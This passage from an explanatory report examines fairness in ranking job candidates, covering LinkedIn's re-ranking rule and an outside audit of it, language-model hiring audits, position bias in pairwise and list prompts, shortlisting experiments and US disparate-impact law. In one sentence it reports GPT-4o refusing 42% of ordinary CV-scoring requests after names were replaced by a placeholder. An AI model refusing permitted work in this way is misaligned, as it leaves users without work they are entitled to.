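2. If any group is below its minimum, take that group's best remaining candidate. If several groups are below, take the one whose next candidate scores highest.
3. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring next candidate from the groups that have not reached their maximum.

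In the six-candidate example, each group's target is 50%. A1 takes first place on score. Each group must have at least one candidate in the first two places, so B1 goes second, ahead of A2. A2 takes third on score, and B2 takes fourth because each group must have at least two candidates in the first four. The final order is A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3.

The top two now has one person from each group, NDCG is 1 and the exposure ratio has risen from 0.60 to 0.75. FA\*IR with the same 50% target leaves the list unchanged, because its statistical test doesn't require a change in a list this short. With its uncorrected table, FA\*IR produces DetGreedy's order only if the target p rises to 0.7.

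DetGreedy always meets every minimum when there are two or three groups, but with four or more it can miss some, because it fills places by score without checking whether several groups will later need the same place. An employer who balances gender and age together soon has four or more groups. Geyik and colleagues also offer two versions that look ahead, and another algorithm, DetConstSort, that provably meets the minimums for any number of groups. In simulations with two to ten groups, DetGreedy had the highest NDCG of the four algorithms.

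LinkedIn tested the rule for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked results:

| Measure | Ranked by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in which no gender fell below its minimum at any depth | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent and accepted | – | No significant change (within 1%) |

Skew@k is the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top k to its target share, and MinSkew@k is the lowest Skew@k of any group. A MinSkew@k of zero means that every group has exactly its target share. With natural logarithms, as the definition specifies, −0.259 means that the worse-off gender had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. However, the worked example in the same publication gives the logarithm of 0.5 as −0.3, which is the base-10 value. If the published results also use base 10,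 the shares are 55% and 97.5% of the target.

LinkedIn then applied the rule to all Recruiter users. The unchanged message counts are good evidence that recruiters found the re-ranked candidates about as useful. The published results don't break the messages down by gender, so they show that the lists became more balanced but not whether more women heard from recruiters.

### What the choice of loss still affects

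Under a rule like this, score differences between groups have almost no effect on the ranking. If a badly biased model scored every B in the example 0.3 lower, sorting by score would put all As above all Bs, and the exposure ratio would fall to 0.55. DetGreedy would still return A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3.

In the third step, the rule compares scores across groups to decide which group takes a place that the rounding leaves open. Behzad, Devic and colleagues, who audited LinkedIn's recruiter search, therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that the rule never compares people from different groups. In the example, A goes first in each pair because its scores are higher. This advantage shrinks as lists get longer. If two equal groups alternate over 100 places and the same one always goes first, the exposure ratio is about 0.95. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings*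 notes that breaking ties arbitrarily can also favour one group.

So re-ranking overrides most of the cross-group disparities that the earlier checks measure, including group gaps in calibration, squeezed scores and low cross-group pair accuracy. The scores still determine who fills each group's places, so the choice among pointwise, pairwise and listwise training then depends on how accurately each one orders people within a group.

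LinkedIn's 2018 comparison favoured pairwise training over pointwise, but some of the gain may have come from ranking men relative to women, and re-ranking would largely discard that ordering. The comparison therefore doesn't settle which method is better when the results will be re-ranked. A developer who knows that a re-ranker will follow could train only on pairs from the same group. Without the re-ranker, this would be risky because nothing would keep the two groups' scores comparable.

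Biased labels can distort the order within a group, and DetGreedy does not correct this. If past recruiters overlooked people like B2, the model might score B2 at 0.3, below the unqualified B3 at 0.4. DetGreedy then returns A1, B1, A2, B3, A3, B2. Group B has its full share of every prefix of even length, but B2, who is qualified, is ranked last.

A fixed score cut-off also undoes the correction. An employer who reads every CV that scores 0.7 or more sees A1, A2 and B1, whatever order the re-ranker put them in.

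### An outside audit of LinkedIn's recruiter search

LinkedIn said in 2023 that it would explore audits by outside experts, according to Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. Behzad, Devic and colleagues did such an audit without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026.

The researchers used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper subscription at $170 a month, because the full product requires an established company and a contract worth many thousands of dollars. Between December 2024 and May 2025, a script ran 78 searches from New York and recorded about 26,000 candidates. Forty searches were plain job titles such as "civil engineer", and the other 38 were detailed queries that a language model drafted from real job ads. The script never opened a profile, because LinkedIn uses those clicks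 to adjust later results. It repeated most searches on several days.

The auditors inferred gender from first names, mainly with US Social Security records. The inferred gender matched their own reading of names and photos in 95% of 5,700 profiles. The race results are far less reliable, because automated labels in four categories agreed with the annotators only 65.5% of the time, and 72% after the auditors merged everyone who was not white into one group.

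In nearly all of the detailed searches, women had less than their share of the top 25 places, and the gap had mostly closed by about rank 75. The average MinSkew@25 was −0.360 (95% confidence interval −0.418 to −0.302), which corresponds to the worse-off gender getting about 70% of its target share. Statistical tests rejected LinkedIn's published value of −0.011 at 25, 50, 75 and 100 places.

Those tests show that the lists lack the close balance DetGreedy should produce. If 30% of the matching candidates are women, DetGreedy guarantees them seven of the top 25 places, and MinSkew@25 can't fall below −0.07. The tests alone don't show bias, because −0.011 is a much stricter standard than chance. Shuffling a large pool with 30% women would give an average MinSkew@25 of about −0.22. The shortfall nearly always affected the same gender, which is stronger evidence of a disadvantage because random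 order and random labelling errors wouldn't produce that pattern.

Behzad and colleagues take the narrowing gap further down the list as a sign that LinkedIn still uses some form of re-ranking. This is weak evidence, because every group has exactly its share of the pool by the end of a list, so the gap has to close however the candidates are ordered. Six of the eight searches with the most complete data had fewer than 200 candidates, so their top 100 covered more than half of the pool.

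The auditors also repeated searches and measured how many people dropped out of the top places. Between the first day and later ones, women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 about seven percentage points more often than men. A recruiter who repeats a search may therefore stop seeing women sooner. The cause is unclear. People may have left because they found jobs, or women may have ranked closer to the cut-off, where a small change in score is enough to push someone out.

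Recruiter Lite hides the details of people more than three connections away from the account holder, so the auditors skipped them. The visible part of a list could therefore be unbalanced even if LinkedIn had balanced the full list. At least 34 of the 72 searches in the statistical tests were plain job titles, for which the auditors had collected only the top 200 and had to estimate the gender mix of the pool. They also couldn't know which rule LinkedIn was running in 2025, because the last public description dated from 2019. To settle these questions, they ask LinkedIn for research access to the search system and for test accounts that real recruiters never see.

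### Re-ranking or constraints in training

Geyik and colleagues chose re-ranking mostly for engineering reasons. One service can re-rank the output of any model and keeps working when the model changes. It can also run last, after business rules such as removing people who already work at the recruiter's company, which might upset a balance learned in training. Removing bias in training is harder because other features reveal gender and engineers keep changing both features and models. Geyik and colleagues see re-ranking as a fail-safe that can be used alongside better training.

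Re-ranking also enforces its rule on each list, while a constraint learned in training may not hold for new vacancies, as Narasimhan and colleagues showed in their expert-search experiment.

Re-ranking candidates by group after scoring requires the system to know each candidate's group at the time of the search, a requirement that training methods such as DELTR can avoid. This is a serious obstacle for race and ethnicity, which most LinkedIn members in the US haven't reported. Re-ranking by group also raises legal questions that differ from country to country.

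Unlike re-ranking, training under a constraint can improve a poor model if the model learns to avoid a biased feature, as Fair-PG-Rank did. This may also improve the order within the group. Sonoda reports that constraints in training generally give a better balance of accuracy and fairness than corrections afterwards, though the training can be unstable.

DetGreedy takes its target share from the people who matched the search. If the retrieval stage misses qualified women because they describe their work in different words, the target for women falls too, and a list that meets it exactly still underrepresents them. The rule also assumes that the matching men and women are equally qualified on average. Where that is false, it moves people up or down for reasons unrelated to the job.

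Re-ranking moves some candidates down, and it is easy to see which ones. In the example, A2, with a score of 0.8, now ranks below B1, with 0.7. If the model underrates group B and overrates group A, as the calibration check on these six candidates suggested, the swap corrects an error. If the scores are right, A2 has lost a place to a weaker candidate. The re-ranked list is the same in both cases, so an employer has to compare the scores with outcomes to tell which is true.

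## Language models asked to score, compare or order candidates

An employer can also rank applicants without training a ranker, by giving a general-purpose language model the job ad and CVs as plain text. A recruiter can ask the model to score one CV out of 100, choose between two, or put twenty in order. Researchers call these pointwise, pairwise and listwise prompts, after the three kinds of training loss.

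A developer chooses a loss once, for training, but anyone who rewrites a prompt can change its format, and the language model may never have been trained to rank. A model that reads several CVs together can also give a different answer if the CVs are presented in a different order. A ranker that scores candidates one by one cannot make this error.

### What each format asks for, and how often

*Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) describes how each format turns a model's answers into a ranking of search results. A pointwise prompt asks whether one document is relevant. A "yes" given with probability p scores 1 + p, and a "no" with probability p scores 1 − p. So a 70% "yes" scores 1.7, a 90% "no" scores 0.1, and every "yes" ranks above every "no". This scoring method needs the model's probabilities, which some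 commercial services don't provide. Auditors and employers often ask the model for a mark on a scale instead.

A pairwise prompt gives the model two documents, and the model picks the better one. Qin and colleagues run each pair twice, with the order swapped. The winner gets a point if the two answers agree, and otherwise each document gets half a point. Sorting the documents by points gives the ranking. A listwise prompt gives the model many documents with identifiers, and the model outputs the identifiers in ranked order. The listwise methods of the time included 10 or 20 documents per prompt and moved this window along the list.

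For n candidates, the formats need very different numbers of calls to the model:

| Format | Calls | Calls for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| A score for each CV | n | 100 |
| Every pair, in both orders | n(n − 1) | 9,900 |
| Sorting by pairwise choices, in both orders | roughly 2n log₂ n | about 1,300 |
| Ten passes up the list, comparing neighbours in both orders | up to 20(n − 1) | 1,980 |
| One list holding everyone | 1 | 1 |
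| Windows of 20 that move ten places at a time | n/10 − 1 | 9 |

The six-candidate example takes six calls, 30 calls or one call. With 100 candidates and every pair, the model reads each CV 198 times.

In 2023, pairwise prompts performed well enough to justify their extra computation. On one web-search test, a model with 20 billion parameters reached an NDCG@10 of 0.707 with pairwise prompts and 0.654 with yes/no prompts. Very few of its listwise answers were usable, because it listed only a few documents or repeated the documents in numerical order. Qin and colleagues concluded that choosing between two texts is easier for such a model than estimating a calibrated probability or ordering a whole list.

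Another weakness of pointwise prompts is that the answer scale limits how finely they can rank. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge 15,406 chatbot answers, about four to a question. When the models could only accept or reject, answers tied for first place on 77% to 78% of the questions. With a scale from 0 to 100, answers still tied for first on 40% to 47%, because the models mostly used multiples of five. When job candidates tie, the order in which the recruiter reads their CVs depends on something else, often the order in which the system stored them.

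Only the pointwise format gives an auditor a score to check for calibration by group. Numerical scores also generally separated stronger from weaker qualifications better than pass/fail answers did in *Can AI Judge You?*, which tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs.

### Audits of one CV at a time

Most audits of language models in hiring use the pointwise format. They take one CV, change only the cues to the person's identity, and compare the model's answers.

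Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call an applicant for a phone interview, to be answered with a single word, yes or no. Each applicant came in two versions, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. Every model judged 24,024 such pairs for real entry-level job postings in the US.

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

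Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from the older generation. The prompts also gave only the company, job title, location and date of each posting, so the models had few requirements to judge against. A yes/no answer reveals a preference only when the preference is strong enough to change the answer. GPT-3.5 gave both versions the same answer in 94% of pairs, and the audit doesn't show which version it would have put first in those pairs.

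A finer scale reveals smaller preferences. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 Japanese-style CVs from 1 to 10 under men's and women's names. CVs with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average. If every difference was one point, a woman's name raised the score of about 16 more CVs in every 100 than it lowered. Telling the models to ignore name and gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name nearly eliminated the gap. Removing the name also caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter.

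Asking for a salary estimate can produce the opposite result. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. Male versions got higher average estimates than female versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

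The male and female versions also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. On 300 CVs with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in every case.

A model that accurately predicts that employers pay women less would produce this salary gap, but might still rank the woman as more suitable for an interview. These results therefore don't contradict the audits in which women did better, and an employer can't infer a model's ranking bias from its salary bias.

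Small gaps in scores can matter more once candidates are sorted. If 30 of 100 applicants tie on 8 out of 10, one extra mark moves a person past the other 29. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) added cues about sex, age, residence, language or disability to CVs, then ranked the CVs by how closely their text matched a job. Changes in score and in who stayed on the shortlist were within tolerance for every cue. Some results were borderline on NDCG and on a measure of how far candidates moved in rank. One of these was for the neutral version with no added cue, so a borderline result is not necessarily a sign of bias.

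### Two formats, two definitions of fair

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested pairwise comparison and scoring on the same CVs. They had a language model write one nameless CV for each of 100 job ads from Singapore. They then made 40 copies of each CV that differed only in an added section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, with five copies written to suggest each of eight groups, such as Malay women or Chinese men. Models identified ethnicity and gender from these copies almost perfectly, so removing names does not hide group membership.

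In the pairwise test, 18 models compared every copy with the original, which had no such section. The researchers asked in both orders and counted a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. In the pointwise test, the models marked all 41 CVs for a job from 1 to 100, and the researchers measured how often each group's CVs shared the top mark. They then measured each model's distance from an ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1:

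| | Pairs | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Copies win 50% of the time | All 41 CVs share the top mark |
| Mean distance from the ideal | 0.201 | 0.702 |
| Mean gap between the best- and worst-placed groups | 0.065 | 0.063 |

The distances from fairness for scoring and comparing measure different things, so although the distance is three and a half times as large for scoring, scoring is not necessarily less fair. Two hypothetical models illustrate this.

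The first model gives every CV a random mark of 70, 71 or 72. If it also chose between CVs at random, the copies would win as often as they lose, so the distance for pairs would be 0. But only a third of the CVs would share the top mark, so the distance for scores would be 0.67. The second model rates CVs higher when they have the added section and treats all the copies alike. The copies therefore win every comparison with the original, and the distance for pairs is 1. All 40 copies share the top mark, and because the researchers average only over the eight groups, the distance for scores is 0.

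Chance differences in opposite directions cancel in a win rate, but they all count against the model in a test based on top marks. A CV one point below the highest of 41 marks fails that test just as one 30 points below does. So 0.201 and 0.702 are not comparable and do not show that pairwise prompts are fairer.

The 0.702 means that, on average, only about 30% of equally qualified CVs shared the top mark. An employer who read only those would pass over the rest for reasons unrelated to the job. This makes the shortlist arbitrary, but doesn't show that it disadvantages one group more than another.

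The gap between groups is a more direct answer to that question, and it was almost the same in both formats. Relative to the average rate, however, the gap is larger for scores, because 6.3 points is about a fifth of an average top-mark rate of 30%, while 6.5 points is about a ninth of an average win rate of 60%. Chance also inflates both gaps, because each is the difference between the best and worst of eight groups. If an unbiased model gave the top mark to a random 30% of CVs, the best and worst of eight groups of 500 CVs would still differ by about six points on average.

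The models largely agreed on the order of the groups, which is better evidence of bias. Their agreement was 0.73 for pairs and 0.48 for scores, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Chinese men did best on average in both formats, Indian candidates did worst in pairs, and Malay women did worst in scores. In a follow-up with four models, the CVs differed only in the languages listed. The version with Mandarin won most often with all four models, although no job required it. The gap between the best- and worst-placed languages ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points.

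The pairwise test compared every candidate with the original CV, so it never compared a Chinese candidate directly with a Malay one. It therefore doesn't measure cross-group pair accuracy, and a model could behave differently when both candidates have visible backgrounds.

### Whether the format changes the gap between groups

Hardly any audits change only whether the model scores, compares or orders candidates. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), who work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, tested one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They combined skills, experience, rates, reputation and names into 10,800 invented profiles of software developers and had the model score each one for 16 projects. On a 10-point scale, a woman's name changed the score by 0.002 and an Arabic man's name by 0.001, and neither change was statistically significant.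 Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points.

Hoffmann and colleagues then asked the model to rank profiles side by side. It relied more on matching skills, but also more on socio-demographic characteristics. They call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one model, but it suggests that a model can pass a score-based audit and still show bias when an employer uses it to rank.

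*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) found no such difference in a comparison of four pointwise and two listwise rerankers, all language models trained to rank. The data came from a 2022 competition on ranking Wikipedia articles fairly. The fairness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how closely the exposure of groups of articles in the top ten matches a target. The target gives equal weight to the mix of groups among relevant articles and the mix in the world's population.

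For one set of starting rankings, the results were:

| Ranking | NDCG@10 | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting order, from a keyword search | 0.540 | 0.336 |
| Two listwise rerankers | 0.712 to 0.760 | 0.338 |
| Four pointwise rerankers | 0.526 to 0.721 | 0.337 to 0.344 |

Relevance varied a great deal, but the fairness scores ranged only from 0.333 to 0.353 across all the settings. The researchers found every reranker equivalent in fairness to its starting order, within a tolerance of 0.05.

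That tolerance is two and a half times the whole range, so the test could hardly have found a difference. The measure may also be too coarse, because it combines eight attributes, including gender, occupation and geography, and ten places can't match a target spread over so many combinations. Even a starting order built from the correct relevance judgements scored only 0.352. When attributes were measured one at a time, the scores were much higher and the two formats still overlapped. For gender, the listwise models scored 0.90 and 0.93 on a combined measure of relevance and fairness, and the pointwise models scored 0.81 to 0.94.

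These articles also had no applicant names that could affect a model's ranking. The study is good evidence that better relevance doesn't by itself make exposure fairer, but only weak evidence that an employer can ignore the format.

### Preference for a slot

In pairwise prompts, many models favour either the first or the second CV regardless of its content. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to choose a winner, they picked the same position both times, so that the order decided the winner, in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model.

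Gondara and colleagues separate the model's preference for a candidate's content, q, from its preference for the first slot, b. Verdicts run from +2 for a strong win by the candidate in the first slot to −2 for a strong win by the candidate in the second. The verdict is q + b when the candidate is shown first and −q + b when it is shown second, so the average of the two verdicts is b and half their difference is q. For example, if a candidate wins by 2 when shown first and the verdict after the swap is a tie, b and q are both 1.

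DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B had a b of −0.33, a mild preference for the second slot. Nvidia's Nemotron had a b of +0.89, a strong preference for the first. When both slots held the same answer, DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie at least 95% of the time, while Nemotron did so only 42% of the time.

The effect grew when the researchers ran a small tournament for each question, always putting the answer listed earlier in the first slot. On questions with four answers, the first-listed answer won 67.5% of Nemotron's tournaments, and the last-listed answer won 44.6% of DeepSeek's. Without a position effect, both figures would be 25%.

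Those texts were summaries and chatbot answers, but the problem also affects CVs. In *Can AI Judge You?*, the order of the CVs in a pair significantly changed which one the models picked, whereas names that suggested race, ethnicity or caste had little or no effect. The paper also cites Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which preferences for a position in the order rivalled the demographic effects the audit was designed to measure.

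Lists add a second problem, because language models can favor certain places in the list or certain labels, such as the letter A. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, call these position bias and token bias. Models can also overlook documents in the middle of a long prompt. An employer can't avoid labels, because without them a model would need to repeat the whole CV to identify its choice.

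### When the input order follows the groups

Slot preference does not depend on gender or ethnicity, so it disadvantages a group only if that group's CVs tend to appear in the worse slots. This can easily happen, because systems often feed CVs to the language model in the order an earlier ranker gave them. Alphabetical order by surname could have the same effect, since surnames vary with ethnicity.

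Suppose a language model re-ranks the six candidates by comparing every pair. It always picks a qualified candidate over an unqualified one, but when two candidates are equally qualified, it chooses by slot. The system gives the first slot to whichever candidate was higher in the old ranking (A1, A2, B1, A3, B2, B3).

| How the system asks | Final order | Exposure ratio | Worse-placed group |
|---|---|---|---|
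| Once per pair, model prefers the first slot | A1, A2, B1, B2, A3, B3 | 0.64 | B |
| Once per pair, model prefers the second slot | B2, B1, A2, A1, B3, A3 | 0.64 | A |
| Both orders, old ranking breaks ties | A1, A2, B1, B2, A3, B3 | 0.64 | B |
| Both orders, random choice breaks ties | Varies | 1 on average | Neither |

All of these rankings have an NDCG of 1. Replacing one model with another can reverse which group is at a disadvantage, even if neither model uses group membership to rank candidates.

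The third row is the easiest to overlook. Asking about each pair in both orders removes the slot preference, because conflicting answers become ties. Qin and colleagues break ties with the initial ranking, which is reasonable for web pages. In hiring, it restores any advantage that the old ranker gave group A. The same happens with pointwise prompts if the system leaves tied CVs in their old order.

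Real slot preferences are weaker than in this example, and a formula gives the effect. Suppose the model picks the first of two equally good candidates with probability 0.5 + d. Let r be the share of cross-group pairs in which the A comes first. Then

A's win rate against equally good Bs = 0.5 + d × (2r − 1)

The effect disappears if the first slot has no advantage (d = 0) or if group A's candidate is listed first in half of the comparisons (r = 1/2). In the old ranking, r is 8/9. If the first slot won all of the 24% to 53% of pairs decided by order, and the other pairs split evenly, d would be between 0.12 and 0.265. Group A would then win 59% to 71% of its comparisons with equally good candidates from group B.

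The tournament figures are similar for four equally good candidates, two from each group, with an A first and a B last. A model with Nemotron's tendencies would choose an A as the overall winner 78% of the time, an impact ratio of 0.28. One with DeepSeek's tendencies would choose a B 63% of the time, a ratio of 0.59 in the other direction.

A careful audit can miss this disparity. Tan and colleagues, for example, ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results, which is the right way to isolate the effect of the cues on a CV. But an employer who runs each comparison only once, in a fixed order, also gets the effect of position. To detect it, an auditor needs a log of each CV's position in the prompt to check whether one group came first more often.

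### Removing the effect of order

Running each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. An employer who can't afford the extra calls can put the two CVs in random order instead, which brings r to about one half. Like drawing rankings at random, this protects the groups on average but not each person.

Swapping doesn't extend easily to lists, because 15 CVs have 1.3 trillion possible orders. Shuffling the list once and then rotating it takes only 15 calls to put every CV in every position once. Another method is to ask about several random orders and combine the answers. Du and Liu report that earlier researchers tried this for general recommendations.

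A developer can also train a listwise model to be less sensitive to order. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) includes shuffled and rotated versions of each list in the training data, so that relevant texts appear equally often at every position. It also estimates how often a text moves from each input position to each output position, and uses these estimates to balance how much each text counts in training. This resembles the weighting that corrects for recruiters who read from the top. Du and Liu instead change how their model attends to the CVs and encodes their positions, and add corrections that need no further training. These methods require access to the model itself, so an employer who sends prompts to a commercial service has to rely on shuffling, swapping and random tie-breaking.

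## From a ranked list to a shortlist: what recruiters do and what the law tests

Exposure ratios are based on the assumption that a candidate's chance of selection depends on their place on the list. Legal tests are mostly based on how many people an employer selects, which also depends on the recruiter's preferences. Two experiments measured how much changing the order of the list changes the shortlist.

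### Two experiments with ranked lists

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports a hiring simulation with 1,079 US participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork site. The candidates came from TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, and were divided into three sets, each with seven men and three women. Each participant saw candidates in one of three orders (TaskRabbit's own, a random one, or one produced by DetGreedy, LinkedIn's re-ranking rule) and chose four people for each of three tasks: moving house, staffing an event and shopping.

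The fair ranking improved the outcomes of the under-represented group, but the size of the effect depended on the task and on the candidates' profiles. DetGreedy is a weak intervention here, since with three women among ten candidates it guarantees one in the first four places, while a random choice of four would include 1.2 on average. Participants also had their own ideas of fairness. Sühr and colleagues attribute individual fairness (treating similar people alike) to 35.0% of them and demographic parity to 12.4%.

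In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (December 2025), Fabris, Rus and colleagues report a similar experiment on ethnicity in Europe. They invented ten job openings with 20 applicants each, divided between people with European and non-European names. Half of the non-Europeans differed from the Europeans only in their names. The other half were recent migrants, with foreign employers and universities on their CVs and less common terms for the same work, such as "production worker" instead of "factory operative".

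The 142 participants, all crowd workers in Europe, saw 10 or 20 applicants per job and had to shortlist one or three. Other crowd workers had already rated every applicant with names and organisations hidden. Of the three rankings, one ordered applicants by these ratings. The other two sorted each group by rating and merged the groups at random, taking the next person from the European group 80% of the time in one ranking and 20% in the other.

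The table shows how much less likely non-Europeans were to reach the shortlist, relative to the European rate. A 12% gap corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.88. The last two columns split the experiments by how strongly participants favoured the top of the list.

| Ranking | Group with more exposure | Gap, all experiments | Gap, strong preference for the top | Gap, weak preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
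| By rating | Nearly equal | 12% | 19% | – |
| Europeans favoured | Europeans | 22% | 41% | 4% |
| Non-Europeans favoured | Non-Europeans | 1% | 2% | 0% |

Under the first ranking, the two groups got nearly equal exposure but unequal shares of the shortlists. If exposure alone decided the outcome, the third ranking would have put non-Europeans as far ahead as the second put Europeans, but it only brought the two groups level. Fabris and colleagues suggest that people look closely only at candidates who seem promising enough at first glance, and that both a low rank and signs of foreignness make a candidate less likely to seem so.

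Most of the disadvantage fell on the recent migrants. Their chance of being shortlisted was 12%, against 18% for non-Europeans who differed only in name and 17% for Europeans. Raters who couldn't see names or organisations had also scored the migrants lower, at 3.04 out of 5 against 3.28, although the researchers had designed the groups to be equally qualified. The unusual wording probably lowered the migrants' chances even without any prejudice about origin. A ranker that matches keywords could also mark them down for their wording, and the recruiter reading its list could then do so again.

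Participants strongly favoured candidates near the top of the list. For jobs where applicants were about equally suitable, only 31% of selections came from the bottom half, compared with the 50% expected if order didn't matter. For jobs where applicants differed more, the figure was 18%, partly because participants rightly chose better candidates, who were usually near the top. Showing full profiles instead of making people click for details raised the bottom half's share of selections from 22% to 27%. Telling participants that an AI had picked the candidates made no significant difference.

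These were crowd workers reading simplified CVs, and the two merged rankings were much cruder than a real re-ranker. The researchers therefore also watched 12 people with recruiting experience work through three of the jobs. Their experience ranged from a handful of hires to more than 1,000. Most read from the top, and some judged the rest against the first strong candidate. Four said that neither rank nor demographics would affect their choice. Four looked for people who already lived near the job, which puts recent migrants at a disadvantage even though it doesn't refer to ethnicity. Most assumed the list was sorted by years of experience or matching skills, but it was sorted by the overall rating.

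Both experiments found that the order of candidates affects who gets picked, so re-ranking is worth doing. But an exposure ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee an impact ratio of 1, and an employer has to measure both.

### The four-fifths guideline

The best-known US test comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. A selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are very small. In the European experiment, the ranking by rating passes the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.88, although its gap was statistically significant. The ranking that favoured Europeans narrowly fails with a ratio of 0.78.

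Failing the test does not make a practice illegal. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can defend it as job-related and necessary for the business, unless a workable alternative with less adverse impact was available. If the labels are past recruiters' choices, a high NDCG does not establish this defence, because it cannot show that those choices were related to the job.

The guidelines' future is in doubt. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing civil rights law on the basis of disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the government removed references to them from its own personnel rules on July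 31, and that this has limited practical effect on private employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also plans to rescind the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

The disparate-impact provisions remain in Title VII, and only Congress or the courts can remove them. Applicants can still sue under them, and their experts can still calculate impact ratios.

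### New York City's scoring rate

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools no more than a year before using them, and to publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law doesn't set a ratio that tools must meet. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, so an employer who treats a ranking as one factor among several may not be covered.

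If a tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the six-candidate example, the median is 0.65, halfway between B1's 0.7 and A3's 0.6. Two of the three As score above it but only one of the three Bs:

impact ratio = (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5

Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median gives the same impact ratio as shortlisting the top half of the list. Recruiters rarely go that far down. Suppose 50 people from group A and 50 from group B apply. The top ten are all from group A, and the next 40 are 15 from group A and 25 from group B. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1, but a recruiter who calls only the top ten calls no one from group B.

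The scoring rate also doesn't reflect re-ranking, because it is calculated from the scores and not from the order that recruiters see. DetGreedy reorders the example as A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3, which raises the impact ratio for a shortlist of two from 0 to 1. The scoring-rate ratio stays at 0.5 because the scores haven't changed. An employer with a re-ranker could publish a low ratio for a balanced list, or a high ratio for a list that a later business rule has unbalanced.

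Enforcement has been weak. The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

### Why pooled scores can mislead

When a ranker is trained with a pairwise or listwise loss, its scores may not be comparable across vacancies, because adding a constant to every score in a vacancy doesn't change the loss. Putting all the scores in one sample is therefore an unsafe way to audit many vacancies at once, although it is the simplest.

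Suppose 40 As and 20 Bs apply for a welding job, and 20 As and 40 Bs apply for a nursing job. The ranker favours As in both. It also happens to give every nursing applicant a higher score than any welding applicant:

| Sample | As above the median | Bs above the median | Impact ratio | Worse-placed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding only | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.40 | B |
| Nursing only | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 0.50 | B |
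| Both, raw scores | 20 of 60 (33%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 0.50 | A |
| Both, each job's own median | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 0.50 | B |

The pooled scores show the wrong group as worse placed. If the welding scores were higher, the third row would show B as worse placed, though each recruiter's list would stay the same. In the same way, a perfectly fair ranker could get a ratio of 0.5 in either direction.

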